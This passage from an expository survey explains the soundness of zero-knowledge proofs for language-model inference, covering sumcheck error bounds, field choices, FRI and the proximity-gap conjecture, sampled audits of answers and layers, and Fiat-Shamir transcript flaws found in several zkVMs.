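Suppose the prover claims that the sum is 22. The true *g*₁ would fail the check in step 2, so the prover has to send another polynomial, such as 20 + 67*s* + 16*s*². Its values at 0 and 1 are 20 and 103, and 103 is 2 in this field, so they add up to 22. It also agrees with the true *g*₁ at *s* = 5 and *s* = 7. If the verifier picks either number, the new claim is true, and the prover can answer honestly from then on. The prover can choose these two numbers, but two different polynomials of degree 2 never agree at more than two points.

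If the challenge is any other number, the prover is left with another false claim and gets two more lucky numbers in the second round. If the second challenge is neither of those, the check in step 5 exposes the error. The prover therefore succeeds with probability at most 2/101 + 2/101 = 4/101.

The same argument works for any number of rounds ℓ and any degree *d*. In each round, a false claim becomes true with a probability of at most *d*/|F|. Adding up these probabilities gives the error bound of sumcheck:

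> soundness error ≤ ℓ*d*/|F|

Checking the product of two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes 12 rounds. The degree is 2, because each term multiplies a value from *A* by a value from *B* and each factor is linear in every variable. The error is therefore at most 24/|F|.

This covers only the sumcheck, which starts from a claim about *C* at one random point (*u*, *v*). If the prover has committed to a false *C*, the polynomials for the false and true matrices might still agree at that point. The point has 24 coordinates and the polynomials are linear in each, so this adds at most another 24/|F| to the chance that a false proof passes. A GKR proof that never commits to *C* avoids the extra term.

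### Small fields, large fields and extensions

A language model contains many matrix products. Llama-2-7B has 32 layers with seven weight matrices in each, or 224 in all. If a proof runs from the output back to the input, each product gives a false claim another chance to become true. The *union bound* says that the probability of at least one such accident is no larger than the sum of the separate probabilities, here 224 × 24/|F| = 5,376/|F|. (This treats every matrix as 4,096 by 4,096, although some are larger, and leaves out the products inside attention.)

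| Field | One product | 224 products |
|---|---|---|
| 31-bit | 2^-26 | 2^-19 |
| 64-bit | 2^-59 | 2^-52 |
| 31-bit, extended to degree 4 | 2^-119 | 2^-112 |
| 254-bit | 2^-249 | 2^-242 |

In the 31-bit field, a false claim about the whole model could pass verification about once in 400,000 runs. Designers still like small fields because a 31-bit number fits in one machine word and processors can multiply two of them very quickly, while a 254-bit number takes four 64-bit words.

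An *extension field* combines this speed with a lower error. Its elements are short lists of elements from the small field, much as a complex number is a pair of real numbers. In an extension of degree 4, each element consists of four 31-bit numbers, so there are about 2^124 possible challenges. The weights and intermediate results can stay in the small field. Only the challenges and the values calculated from them need the extension, where one multiplication takes up to 16 multiplications in the small field.

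Ethereum's *soundcalc*, which calculates the soundness of hash-based proof systems, can compare such choices. One of its sample questions is what would happen if the zkVM RISC0 moved from a degree-4 extension of BabyBear, a 31-bit field, to a degree-3 extension of Goldilocks, a 64-bit field. For the 224 products, that change would lower the error from about 2^-111 to about 2^-180.

### Retrying in private

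An error of 1 in 400,000 may be acceptable in an interactive proof, because the verifier draws each challenge only after the prover has sent the message it tests, and the verifier sees and rejects every failed attempt. In the escrow protocol of Kang and colleagues, a provider that failed to prove a contested answer would lose its deposit, so it could expect to lose hundreds of thousands of deposits before one false proof passed.

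In a hashed proof, the prover can make as many attempts as it likes and send the verifier only the one that works. Suppose it hashes the false polynomial from the example, whose lucky numbers are 5 and 7, and gets the challenge 23. It can then construct another false polynomial with the lucky numbers 8 and 11, hash that one, and continue until a challenge matches a lucky number. In the field with 101 elements, this takes about 50 tries. In a 31-bit field, it takes about 2^30, or a billion, which an ordinary computer can get through in minutes.

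The figure of 2^30 is larger than the 400,000 runs above because it counts hashes rather than runs. The 224 sumchecks have 2,688 rounds in total, with one hash per round, so 400,000 complete runs also take about 2^30 hashes. Adding rounds raises the error of a single run but doesn't reduce the number of hashes this attack needs, since every hash still has the same chance of success.

Cryptographers therefore analyse hashed proofs by *round-by-round soundness*. They show that a single challenge turns a prover's false claim into a true one with probability at most ε. A prover that computes *Q* hashes then succeeds with probability at most about *Q*ε, so the round with the largest error determines the security level. With the degree-4 extension, a sumcheck round of degree 2 has an error of 2^-123, so an attacker would need about 2^123 hashes. Cryptographers call this 123 bits of security. The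 usual target is 128 bits, which standards bodies recommend, according to the Ethereum Foundation post *Shipping an L1 zkEVM #2* (Kadianakis, 2025).

All of this assumes that the hash covers everything it should. A later section describes attacks on proofs in which it doesn't.

### Why lookups need a larger field

A lookup argument usually has a much larger error than a sumcheck. zkLLM's tlookup compares two sums of fractions at a random number β. The sum for the secret array has *D* terms, and the sum for the table has *N*. Multiplying both sides by all the denominators turns the comparison into an equation between polynomials in β of degree at most *D* + *N* − 1. A false equation can therefore hold for up to *D* + *N* − 1 values of β.

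The activations for a prompt of 2,048 tokens, with 4,096 numbers per token, form an array of 2^23 entries. Checking this array against a table of 2^16 entries has an error bound of about 1 in 250 in a 31-bit field and about 2^-101 in the degree-4 extension. A hashed proof that used this extension for its sumchecks and lookups would therefore have about 101 bits of guaranteed security rather than 123. Sun and colleagues give a looser bound, on the order of *ND*/|F|. For the same array and table, it would be about 2^-85 in the extension, but only about 2^-215 in their own field of about 2^254 elements.

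For a function such as GELU, the random number α that combines each input with its output adds an error of at most *N*/|F|, because a false pair can match a given row of the table for at most one value of α. An honest proof also has a small chance of failing, because β might make a denominator zero. Sun and colleagues report that this never happened in their experiments.

The array must also have fewer than *p* entries, where *p* is the prime on which the field is built, and using an extension field doesn't remove this limit. Adding the same fraction *p* times gives zero in such a field, so a prover could put the same invalid value in exactly *p* places and it would disappear from the sum. A 31-bit prime is about 2 billion, while Llama-2-7B has about 4.3 billion attention scores for a prompt of 2,048 tokens (32 layers with 32 attention heads, each comparing every token with every other).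 A designer working in a 31-bit field would have to split these scores among several lookup arguments.

### Random queries in hash-based proofs

So far the verifier has obtained values such as *w*(5, 3) from a commitment it could rely on. zkLLM and NanoZK both use commitments based on elliptic curves, and Wang notes that NanoZK's would not withstand a quantum computer. Many zkVMs instead use commitments that need only a hash function, and these involve another kind of random challenge.

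The prover evaluates its polynomial at more points than it has coefficients, for example at 2^24 points for 2^20 coefficients, and commits to the list of values with a tree of hashes. It can then reveal single entries with a short proof that they belong to the list. The lists of values of polynomials of limited degree form a *Reed–Solomon code*. The *rate* ρ of the code is the number of coefficients divided by the number of points, here 1/16.

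A cheating prover could commit to a list that comes from no such polynomial. FRI, a protocol by Ben-Sasson, Bentov, Horesh and Riabzev, tests for this by repeatedly halving the polynomial:

1. The verifier sends a random number β.
2. The prover separates the even powers from the odd ones and adds them up again with β as a factor. For β = 10, the polynomial 3 + 5*x* + 2*x*² + 4*x*³ gives the parts 3 + 2*y* and 5 + 4*y*, which combine to 53 + 42*y*. The prover commits to the new, shorter list of values.
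3. Both sides repeat this until only a constant is left.
4. The verifier picks random positions and asks for the entries there. Two entries of one list determine one entry of the next, so the verifier can check every halving at those positions.

Step 4 can't reliably detect a single wrong entry among 2^24. FRI shows only that the list is close to one from a polynomial, and the rest of the proof system has to allow for the difference. If a list differs from every valid list in at least a share δ of its entries, one query misses the problem with probability at most about 1 − δ, and *s* independent queries all miss it with probability at most about (1 − δ)^*s*.

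A script published by Cantina, a platform for security reviews, does the calculation for OpenVM, a zkVM. At a rate of 1/16 with δ = 0.46875, each query adds 0.9125 bits, so 88 queries give 80.3 bits. The prover must also solve a hash puzzle before it learns which positions the verifier will query, a technique known as *grinding*. The puzzle takes about 2^20 tries and must be solved again for each attempt at cheating, which adds 20 bits and brings the total to 100.3. The random numbers in step 1 and those that combine up to 2,000 columns of values into one test have their own error, equivalent to 87.51 bits, and another puzzle adds 12 bits to that. The lower total, 99.51 bits, is the security of this configuration, and extra queries would not raise it.

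### The proximity-gap conjecture

A larger δ makes each query more likely to catch a false proof, so the designer wants δ to be as large as possible. But the argument works only if combining lists that are far from the code almost never produces a list close to it. Otherwise a prover could start with a bad list and end up with one that passes the queries. *Optimal Proximity Gaps for Subspace-Design Codes and (Random) Reed-Solomon Codes* (Goyal and Guruswami, 2025) describes the property that rules this out, called a *proximity gap*. In a suitably structured collection of lists, such as all the combinations of two lists, either every member is within δ of the code or most members are not.

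Mathematicians have proved this for Reed–Solomon codes up to the *Johnson radius*, δ = 1 − √ρ. Many designers assumed that it also holds almost up to 1 − ρ, the *capacity* of the code. No list can be further away than that, because some polynomial of the permitted degree always passes through a share ρ of the entries. The assumption saves many queries. At a rate of 1/16, the three choices of δ compare as follows, although real designs stay slightly below the last two limits:

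| δ | Bits per query | Queries for 80 bits | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1 − ρ)/2 = 0.469 | 0.91 | 88 | proven |
| 1 − √ρ = 0.75 | 2 | 40 | proven |
| 1 − ρ = 0.9375 | 4 | 20 | conjectured until November 2025 |

Three papers published within about a week of each other in November 2025 showed that the assumption fails near capacity. *On Reed–Solomon Proximity Gaps Conjectures* (Crites and Stewart, 2025) disproved several versions of it that the security estimates for FRI and its successors DEEP-FRI, STIR and WHIR relied on. The other two are a paper by Diamond and Gruen and *On Proximity Gaps for Reed–Solomon Codes* (Ben-Sasson, Carmon and colleagues, 2025).

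These results rule out a region of settings near capacity, but they do not give anyone a way to forge proofs in the systems now in use. They leave open what happens between that region and the Johnson radius. Crites and Stewart proposed weaker conjectures for this gap. A strong enough version will probably be hard to prove, because they showed that a proof would also settle the long-standing coding theory question of how many errors a Reed–Solomon code can tolerate before the list of possible original messages becomes too long.

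Mohnblatt (2025), in *Proximity Gaps*, estimated that repairing a system by moving to the nearest settings not yet ruled out would make its proofs up to 2–3% larger. Accepting only proven settings would make them about twice as large, which agrees with the increase from 20 to 40 queries in the table. The verifier's time would grow in the same proportions, while the prover's would hardly change. Kadianakis gave a more serious warning, that a system advertised as having 100 bits of security might have only 80. He gave no calculation for a particular system, and the loss depends on how close to capacity its designers had set δ.

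### The move to proven security

Kadianakis announced a schedule for teams whose zkVMs prove Ethereum blocks. The teams were to enter their circuits into *soundcalc* by the end of February 2026 and reach 100 bits of provable security, with proofs of at most 600 KiB, by the end of May. The last milestone is 128 bits with proofs of at most 300 KiB, together with a formal argument that the system is sound when it uses proofs to verify other proofs. Khovratovich, Zapico and Kadianakis (2026) set the deadline for this milestone as early December 2026 in *zkEVM Security Sprint*. They also added lookup arguments to *soundcalc*, so the security level it reports can now include the error from β.

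The Proximity Prize, worth $1 million according to the podcast Zero Knowledge, rewards a proof or disproof of the remaining conjectures. Goyal and Guruswami proved optimal proximity gaps for Reed–Solomon codes with randomly chosen evaluation points and for some related codes, and *Optimal Proximity Gap for Folded Reed–Solomon Codes via Subspace Designs* (2026) covers a variant that groups several values into one entry. FRI normally uses regularly spaced points because its halving step needs them, so a system would have to switch to a different error-correcting code to benefit from these theorems.

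The question was still open in August 2026. The Ethereum Foundation's *Raising machine-checked security benchmarks to advance hash-based SNARKs through agentic collaboration* (2026) states that deployed systems aim for 128 bits of security but fully reach that level only if the conjectures hold. It also announces a public contest in which people use AI agents to improve the proven bound for one code, and the proof assistant Lean checks every entry.

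### What machine-learning systems state

The conjecture matters to anyone who runs a neural network inside a hash-based zkVM. It does not affect zkLLM, NanoZK or Jolt Atlas, because they all use elliptic-curve commitments.

Sun and colleagues give the most usable figures for a language-model system. zkLLM's verifier draws the challenges itself from a field of about 2^254 elements. They give the errors only as orders of magnitude and do not add them up, but the errors calculated above for matrix products and lookups are all below 2^-200. For the commitment, they require a field of at least about 2^(2λ) elements for λ bits of security, which comes to 127 bits here. The factor of 2 is needed because the best general attack on an elliptic curve takes about √n steps for a curve of n elements. More challenges would not make zkLLM any safer, because the commitment is the weaker part.

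Of these designers, only Wang states a total. NanoZK produces separate proofs for the layers, the input and the output, so a model with 32 layers has 34 parts. Wang allows each part an error of 2^-128 for its proof and twice that for the links to its neighbours. The total is 102 × 2^-128, or about 3 × 10^-37, provided the verifier checks every part. Splitting the model this way reduces security by less than 7 bits. Wang assumes the figure of 2^-128 per proof rather than deriving it from the size of the circuits. It is plausible for the polynomial checks, because NanoZK also uses a field of about 2^254 elements, but a prover with enough computing power could still attack the elliptic curve.

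Other descriptions give fewer of the details needed to calculate soundness error. Benno and colleagues divide a Jolt Atlas proof into seven stages, most of them groups of sumchecks, and explain which stages depend on the results of others, but they don't give an error for any stage. Their commitment scheme, HyperKZG, normally runs on curves with fields of 254 bits or more, where the sumcheck errors would be negligible. Gold and colleagues define soundness for JSTprove as rejection of false statements "except with negligible probability" and describe its circuits for an unspecified prime *p*. JSTprove relies on sumcheck, so a false proof could take a billion tries or an infeasible number, depending on the size of the field from which it draws its challenges.

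## What is lost when only some layers or some answers are proved?

The error probabilities in the previous section apply to complete proofs, which cover every operation behind an answer. *zkComposer* (Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues, 2026) calls the computational overhead of such proofs prohibitive in existing systems and notes that extra processor threads help little, because these systems build a single proof for the whole model. Song considers an earlier system, FlashProve, the most efficient so far, and puts its proving time per graphics card at about 71 to 93 times what an ordinary server takes to process the prompt.

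A provider can avoid most of this proving work by proving only a random share of its answers in full, or only some of the layers behind an answer. Either way, the probability that a false answer goes undetected is far from negligible.

### Auditing a share of the answers

Gong and colleagues describe a service in which the provider commits to its weights in advance and returns answers without proofs. Later, a customer or auditor picks an answer and asks for a proof. To produce it, the provider either reruns the calculation, which the committed seed makes repeatable, or uses saved intermediate values. The provider cannot prove a false answer, so auditing one exposes the provider. A refusal or a missed deadline has to count as a failed audit, since a cheating provider would otherwise decline.

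Let *f* be the share of false answers and *k* the number of answers that the auditor draws at random. Each draw misses with probability 1 − *f*, so

> probability of catching at least one false answer = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*

If 1% of the answers are false, 299 audits give a 95% chance of catching at least one. For other shares, the numbers are:

| Share of false answers | Audits for 95% | Audits for 99.9% |
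|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 66 |
| 1% | 299 | 688 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 6,905 |

The formula does not include the total number of answers, so a service that handles billions of requests a day needs no more audits than a small one, and the auditing work per request becomes tiny. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) presents an auditing system based on this fact. The prototype slows the server by only about 1%.

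IMMACULATE proves how far the served model's scores for possible next words lie from those of a full-precision reference. Rounding also moves these scores a little, so one answer may not be enough to tell cheating from rounding. If an audit recognises a false answer with probability *d*, the chance that *k* audits catch a provider that falsifies a fraction *f* of its answers is 1 − (1 − *fd*)^*k*. The paper's own example assumes that *f* is 10% and *d* is only 1%, so *fd* is 0.1% and catching the provider takes about 3,000 audits.

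Passing an audit is weak evidence against rare cheating. A provider that falsifies one answer in 1,000 has a 74% chance of passing 299 complete audits. *API-TAIL* describes small shares of false answers as the hard and economically relevant case, since the provider saves money while most answers stay genuine. A service that gives a million answers a day would give nearly 10,000 false ones if the share were just below 1%.

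In IMMACULATE, the auditor poses as an ordinary customer, and the guarantee assumes that the server cannot tell the auditor from other customers. A provider that recognised the auditor's account or style of prompt could answer those requests honestly and cheat on the rest. Sampling from real customers' past answers avoids this, but the auditor then sees those customers' prompts unless the proof hides the input.

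### Proving a share of the layers

NanoZK splits the proof of one answer into a separate proof for each layer. The prover publishes a commitment to each layer's output, called its *activations*. The proof for layer 7 shows that applying the committed weights of layer 7 to the committed output of layer 6 gives the committed output of layer 7. The proof for layer 8 starts from that same commitment, so the prover cannot use different numbers as the input to layer 8.

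Wang reports that the proofs for a 12-layer model total about 83 KB, although the complete layers he measured were much narrower than those of GPT-2. Separate computers can prove different layers at the same time. The verifier can also check only some of the layers, but Wang's guarantee then covers only those, and tampering confined to the other layers goes undetected.

Suppose a provider falsifies one of 32 layers and the verifier checks eight at random. The chance of catching the false layer is 8/32, or 25%. If the provider falsifies the same layer in ten answers and the verifier draws new layers each time, the chance of catching it at least once rises to 1 − 0.75^10, or about 94%. If the verifier checked the same eight layers every time, the chance would stay at 25% however many answers it examined.

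A provider that skips layers to save money usually falsifies more than one. If it skips 16 of the 32, a random check of eight layers misses all the skipped ones with a probability of only about 0.1%. But this high chance of detection disappears if the provider can wait until someone announces an audit before publishing its commitments. It could then serve answers from a cheaper model and run the real model only for the audited ones, replacing the output of the last step with the answer it had already served, so that only that step would be false. The provider therefore has to publish commitments to the activations with every answer.

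Sampling layers doesn't reduce the total amount of proving needed to catch a provider that falsifies a single layer. Suppose a model has 32 layers and 1% of its answers contain one false layer. An audit that samples eight layers of an answer has a 0.25% chance of catching the provider, so a 95% chance of success takes 1,197 audits, or 9,576 layer proofs. Auditing all 32 layers gives the same chance with about a quarter as many audits, but each takes longer, and the 299 audits need 9,568 layer proofs in total.

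### What makes a sample fair

These numbers assume that the prover commits to all the intermediate values before anyone draws the sample. A prover who knew in advance which eight layers would be sampled could calculate those honestly and invent the rest. When whole answers are sampled, the hashes recorded in the escrow protocol of Kang and colleagues serve as this commitment.

The prover must not be able to choose or predict the sample either. Wang suggests computing it from a hash of the published commitments, but then the prover can retry in private, as it can with hashed challenges. Each time it changes the random number that hides the activations in a commitment, it gets a new sample. A sample of eight layers misses a single false one three times out of four, so the prover would need only 1.3 attempts on average, and the 25% chance of detection would give almost no protection. The verifier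 can prevent this by supplying a random number to determine the sample after it receives the commitments.

FlashProve-Next also draws its sample by hashing, but it takes enough samples to make retries very unlikely to succeed. It splits the calculation behind an answer into many small blocks and checks a random selection. If a share σ of the calculation is false, *k* samples miss it with probability (1 − σ)^*k*. Song allows the prover 2^64 attempts and aims to keep its overall chance of success below 2^-40, so each attempt can have at most about a 2^-104 chance. For σ = 50%, this takes 105 samples in each of three groups, or 315 in total. A second mode, which uses an external seed, takes 153 samples for a target error of 2^-20 with 2^30 attempts allowed.

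The guarantee in FlashProve-Next covers only providers that falsify at least the share σ. With the default of 50%, a provider could falsify just under half of the calculation behind every answer and the guarantee would not apply. The risk is greatest for much smaller shares. If 10% of one group is false, 105 samples miss it about once in 64,000 attempts, and a prover who can retry will soon find an attempt that they miss. Lowering σ to 10% extends the guarantee to this case, but it takes 2,073 samples and proving requires about 6.6 times as much computation. Song defends the default by arguing that common ways of cheating falsify far more, since a provider that sends a request to a cheaper model makes every block false.

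### Choosing layers by importance

Wang proposes that a verifier with a limited budget should check the most sensitive layers first. He ranks layers by the average *Fisher information* of their weights, which measures how strongly small changes to the weights affect the model's output probabilities. On GPT-2, the ranking closely matched the damage done by adding random noise to different layers, with a rank correlation of up to 0.92.

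He then compared the top half of the layers with a random half:

| Model | Share of total sensitivity, top half | Random half |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 64.7% | 54.3% |
| TinyLLaMA | 86.0% | 79.3% |
| Phi-2 | 62.4% | 50.6% |

A random half of the layers covers 50% of the total on average, whatever the scores are. The 79.3% for TinyLLaMA therefore suggests an unusual draw or a different way of measuring. This makes the average advantage of 9.6 percentage points that Wang reports hard to interpret.

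Random noise is also a poor model of a cheating provider. The provider has the weights and can calculate the scores itself, while the verifier of a closed model would have to get them from the provider. If the verifier always checks the 16 highest-scoring of 32 layers, the provider can put its false calculation in one of the other 16 and pass every time. A low score offers no protection, because it measures only the effect of small changes, and the provider can replace the layer's entire output with numbers of its choice. Wang presents the method as an efficiency tool and says it requires either a secret selection strategy or a willingness to accept probabilistic detection.

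NanoZK can also draw layers at random with probabilities that follow the scores. This is better than a fixed list, but a layer with 0.5% of the total score would appear in only about 5% of draws of eight. A provider that knows the scores and wants to cheat will cheat on the layer that the verifier is least likely to check, so the guarantee is only as good as the smallest of the 32 layers' probabilities of being drawn. These probabilities add up to eight, so the smallest is at most 25%, and only when all of them are equal.

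Sampling some blocks with higher probability than others makes sense when the probabilities match what the provider could gain by skipping each block. FlashProve-Next samples blocks in proportion to the computation they require, which the model commitment fixes in advance. The more computation a provider skips, the more likely each sample is to expose it.

### Proving slices chosen by hand

*DSperse* (Ivanov, Freiberg and colleagues, 2025) lets the developer cut a network into *slices* of one or more consecutive layers and prove only the slices they consider most important. In a medical or financial service, this might be the part that calculates the final risk score.

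Proving only some layers can work well when only one part of the model is secret. The customer runs the public layers before and after that part, and the provider proves the secret part, so every step is checked. But the provider must reveal the secret part's inputs and outputs. If some layers are neither public nor proved, the provider can falsify their outputs.

Ivanov and colleagues tested their system on a version of LeNet-5 for small colour images, using 70 images. They proved the whole network at once and then as five separate slices:

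| Measurement | Whole network | Five slices |
|---|---|---|
| EZKL, proof time | 478.7 s | 163.2 s |
| EZKL, peak memory including swap | 32.3 GB | 20.1 GB |
| JSTprove, time to compute the witness | 0.27 s | 1.52 s |
| JSTprove, proof time | 9.79 s | 8.87 s |

Slicing reduced EZKL's proof time by 66%. With JSTprove, it reduced proof time by 9% but increased the total time for the witness and proof from 10.1 to 10.4 seconds. In EZKL, the first convolutional slice took 111.5 seconds, while each of the last three took less than three seconds. A developer who proved only the final layers would save almost all of that time, but the proof wouldn't show that those layers had received the correct values computed from the image.

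Ivanov and colleagues warn that the two columns do not offer the same security. DSperse does not cryptographically link the slices, so a provider could prove the first slice on the customer's photograph and the second on numbers from another photograph. All five proofs would be valid, although no single run of the network had produced the output. The verifier can compare the numbers at each boundary if the provider discloses them. If the numbers must stay secret, the proofs would need shared commitments like those in NanoZK. DSperse leaves this check to the surrounding system, which might use audits, repeated runs or financial incentives.

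### When a sample is enough

A complete proof protects each answer. In *Sable*, for example, each hash gives a cheating prover at most a 2^-103.4 chance of getting a false statement accepted. Sampled audits give individual customers very little protection. If an auditor checks one answer in 10,000, any particular false answer has a 99.99% chance of going undetected.

Sampling can still deter a provider that cheats to save money. If one answer in 10,000 is audited, cheating loses money on average once the penalty exceeds 10,000 times the saving per answer, or $100 for a saving of one cent. Deterrence requires someone who can impose the penalty and a provider that cares about it. Guo and colleagues assume a provider with purely economic motives and exclude attacks that use extra computation to serve answers from another model. Their audits therefore don't protect against a provider that is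 willing to spend more to deceive one particular loan applicant.

Wang recommends checking every layer for medical, legal and regulatory decisions, and sampling for services that must answer immediately but can be audited later. A blockchain contract that pays out on a model's answer also needs a complete proof, because one false answer could release all the money.

For a benchmark score, a random sample may be enough. If the developer first publishes all the outputs and then proves that 299 randomly chosen ones are correct, an auditor can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% are false, and so that the published score is off by less than one percentage point. A customer who doubts one specific answer should instead ask for a complete proof of that answer.

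## How can a prover cheat when the challenges are computed by hashing?

An interactive proof convinces only the verifier who takes part in it. Outsiders who read a record of the exchange cannot rule out that the verifier told the prover the challenges in advance. A blockchain contract, or an auditor who checks a proof a year later, needs a proof that works without a live exchange.

The *Fiat-Shamir transform*, which the cryptographers Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir proposed in 1986, computes the challenges with a hash function. It is safe only if the hash input includes every required value, and programmers have repeatedly left some out.

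### The transform and its rule

Prover and verifier each keep a *transcript*, a running record of everything said so far. For a proof of inference, it should work as follows:

1. The transcript starts with the statement, which consists of the proof circuit, the commitment to the weights, the input and the output.
2. The prover adds its first message, such as a commitment to the intermediate values, and hashes the transcript to get the first challenge.
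3. The prover adds its answer and hashes again to get the next challenge, and so on until the proof is complete.
4. The verifier rebuilds the transcript from the values it received, computes the same challenges and checks the equations.

If a prover sees a challenge and then changes an earlier value in the transcript, the challenge changes too, because it is a hash of the transcript. This protects only the values in the transcript. *Unfaithful Claims* (2026), by Himanshu Sheoran and Valter Wik of the security firm OtterSec, gives the rule that a value that affects one of the verifier's equations must enter the transcript before the challenge for that equation is computed.

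Suppose the verifier tests whether 5*v* + 7 = 20 in the field of integers modulo 97, where 5 and 7 come from the hash and the prover supplies *v*. If *v* is not in the transcript, the prover can compute the 5 and the 7 first and then solve for *v*. The prover needs 5*v* = 13, and *v* = 22 works because 5 × 22 = 110, which leaves a remainder of 13. The test passes regardless of what *v* was supposed to represent. If *v* had been in the transcript, changing it to 22 would also have changed the 5 and the 7, perhaps to 61 and 30, and the left side would have been 14 instead of 20.

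A larger field doesn't prevent this, because the prover can solve such an equation with one subtraction and one division in a field of any size. The error probabilities calculated earlier don't apply, because they were calculated for a prover that chose *v* before it knew the challenge.

The same fault can make a sumcheck accept a wrong sum. The neuron in the earlier example had a weighted sum of 72, and the honest prover sent the polynomial 192 − 240*t* − 72*t*². To shorten proofs, implementations often leave out one coefficient, because the verifier can calculate it from the claimed sum. Suppose the prover sends only 197 and −72, the claimed sum is not in the transcript, and the hash gives the challenge *t* = 5. The true polynomial equals −2,808 at that point. The prover looks for a claimed sum that produces the same value and finds 81. From this, the verifier calculates the missing coefficient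 as 81 − 2 × 197 + 72 = −241. The polynomial 197 − 241*t* − 72*t*² also equals −2,808 at *t* = 5, so the verifier accepts 81 as the neuron's weighted sum.

The prover could not have chosen 81 in advance. The number 197 is in the transcript, so a different first coefficient would have produced a different challenge and a different false sum. A cheating prover's control over the false statement depends on how many values the transcript omits and where they appear.

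### "Frozen Heart" and related faults

Trail of Bits, another security firm, found this family of faults in several implementations of zero-knowledge proofs and named it *Frozen Heart* in 2022. The firm defined it as insecure implementations of the Fiat-Shamir transform that let malicious users forge proofs of random statements.

Cryptographers call Fiat-Shamir *weak* when the hash leaves out the statement being proved and *strong* when it includes it. Vac's *Attacks on Fiat-Shamir* illustrates the difference with a proof in which the prover claims to know the secret exponent behind a public number. The weak version hashes only the prover's first message, so a cheating prover can pick the final answer at random, compute the challenge, and then calculate a public number that fits both. The strong version also hashes the public number, so the prover has to fix it before computing the challenge.

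*How to Prove False Statements* (Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov, 2025) cites actual attacks on weak Fiat-Shamir from 2012 onwards, beginning with the online voting system Helios. zkSecurity found a similar fault in the confidential transfers of the blockchain Solana, where one value chosen by the prover was missing from the transcript. An attacker could have created or destroyed tokens at will. The developers paused the feature and later disabled the proof program, and nobody found evidence of an attack.

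A transcript can also be insecure when it includes every value. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-46654* (2026), an entry in a public list of software vulnerabilities, describes a fault in Plonky3, a toolkit for building proof systems. A prover could construct different transcripts that gave the same challenges. In general, this can happen when a program joins values without marking where each one ends. For example, 12 followed by 3 and 1 followed by 23 both become 123. The entry rates the fault's severity 8.9 out of 10 and lists two corrected versions.

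### Six systems with the same fault

OtterSec found values missing from the transcript in six proof systems, most of them zkVMs:

| System | Values missing from the transcript | Reported | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jolt | Claimed sums used in its sumchecks | September 2025 | 3 October 2025 |
| Nexus | Each component's total in the lookup argument | October 2025 | 24 October 2025 |
| Cairo-M | The program's input and output, and the processor's start and end states | October 2025 | 31 October 2025 |
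| Binius64 | The program's public inputs and outputs | December 2025 | 29 December 2025 |
| Expander | The public input | November 2025 | 21 January 2026 |
| Ceno | Results for memory reads, memory writes and lookups | November 2025 | 5 March 2026 |

In Jolt, Nexus and Ceno, the values missing from the hash are intermediate claims inside the proof. A cheating prover can choose a false output and then adjust these claims until the equations hold. For instance, Jolt multiplies each of many claimed sums by a random coefficient and adds the results. If two true sums are 10 and 20 and the coefficients are 3 and 4, the total is 110. The false sums 14 and 17 also give 110, and a prover who knows the coefficients can easily find them. Jolt uses some of these claims in more than one check, so a real attacker has to solve a few linear equations together.

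Nexus splits a computation into components, such as memory and registers, whose lookup totals must add up to zero. The totals also appear in a second equation, and both equations are linear. Cheating in Ceno requires more algebra because Ceno compares the product of all memory reads with the product of all writes. A prover who changes two of the values must solve one linear equation and one that contains their product, such as 2*x* + 3*y* = 18 and *xy* = 12. Substituting one into the other gives a quadratic equation, which leads to two solutions for (*x*, *y*), (6, 2) and (3, 4).

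In Cairo-M, Expander and Binius64, the values left out of the hash are part of the statement being proved. Cairo-M's public data appears in the denominators of fractions, which makes the equations harder to solve, but solving them is still feasible. Binius64 works in a field of 2^128 elements and reduces all the public data to one value in that field. If the data is 512 bits long, at least 2^384 versions of it give the same value.

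OtterSec describes an attack on Expander in which the prover picks a false output and then solves for a public input that makes the check pass. A customer who verifies the proof against their own copy of the input would not accept the altered input. The danger is greater when the verifier takes the input from the prover, or when the public data includes other values the customer does not know in advance.

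OtterSec demonstrated the consequences with proofs certifying that a program had found a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem. No counterexample exists, because mathematicians proved the theorem in the 1990s. OtterSec also set up public exercises where readers could try the same with vulnerable versions of Jolt and Nexus.

Four of the six teams fixed the fault within about a week of the report. Expander took up to three months, and Ceno took about four months. Polyhedra Network's *Help fortify Expander in our $500,000 Bug Bounty* invites such reports from outsiders and leaves the awards to the company's discretion. Sheoran and Wik list their claim as pending.

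### Why the fault keeps coming back

Each repair took only one or two lines of code. OtterSec gives four reasons why experienced teams nevertheless made the same mistake:

- Academic papers usually describe and analyse the interactive protocol, in which the order of messages fixes every value automatically. They often leave out what to hash, so the programmer has to decide.
- Modern systems consist of many modules, and the author of each may assume that another module hashes a given value.
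- Hashing takes time, so developers who compete on speed are tempted to omit values that seem safe to leave out. Sometimes they are right, but only someone who understands the entire protocol can tell.
- Tests normally run an honest prover. Random changes to a proof rarely reveal the fault either, because a forgery needs exactly the right values.

Leaving a value out of the hash can go unnoticed for years. If the prover and verifier both omit the same value, they still compute the same challenges, and every honest proof passes. The fault shows up only when someone looks for a false statement that the verifier accepts.

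One safeguard is to combine the proof and the transcript into a single channel, so that the software automatically hashes each value the prover sends. Halo2, on which ezkl and zkml are built, works this way. This removes one source of error, but a programmer still has to add public inputs to the transcript because they usually reach the verifier separately from the proof. Binius64 also uses a transcript-centred design, and its developers left out the public inputs.

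### Machine-learning tools built on the same code

Several tools for proving neural networks use or grew out of one of the six systems. JSTprove, by Gold and colleagues, makes its proofs with Expander. Their paper dates from October 2025, three months before Expander was fixed, so its experiments used the unfixed version. They also mention that Polyhedra's own machine-learning compiler, zkPyTorch, uses Expander.

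It is unclear whether later releases of JSTprove are safe. Gold and colleagues' instructions for version 1.3.0 don't specify which version of Expander to download, so whether a build includes the fix depends on the day of the download. The instructions for version 2.1.0 specify Expander version af1b7473 but don't mention the fault or whether this version corrects it. Version 2.9.0 switched to a circuit compiler from the company's own repository, and its instructions no longer specify a version of Expander. All three releases carry a warning that JSTprove is experimental and unaudited and should not be used in production. The same uncertainty applies to DSperse, the tool for proving slices of a network, because Ivanov and colleagues offer Expander as one of its two proof systems.

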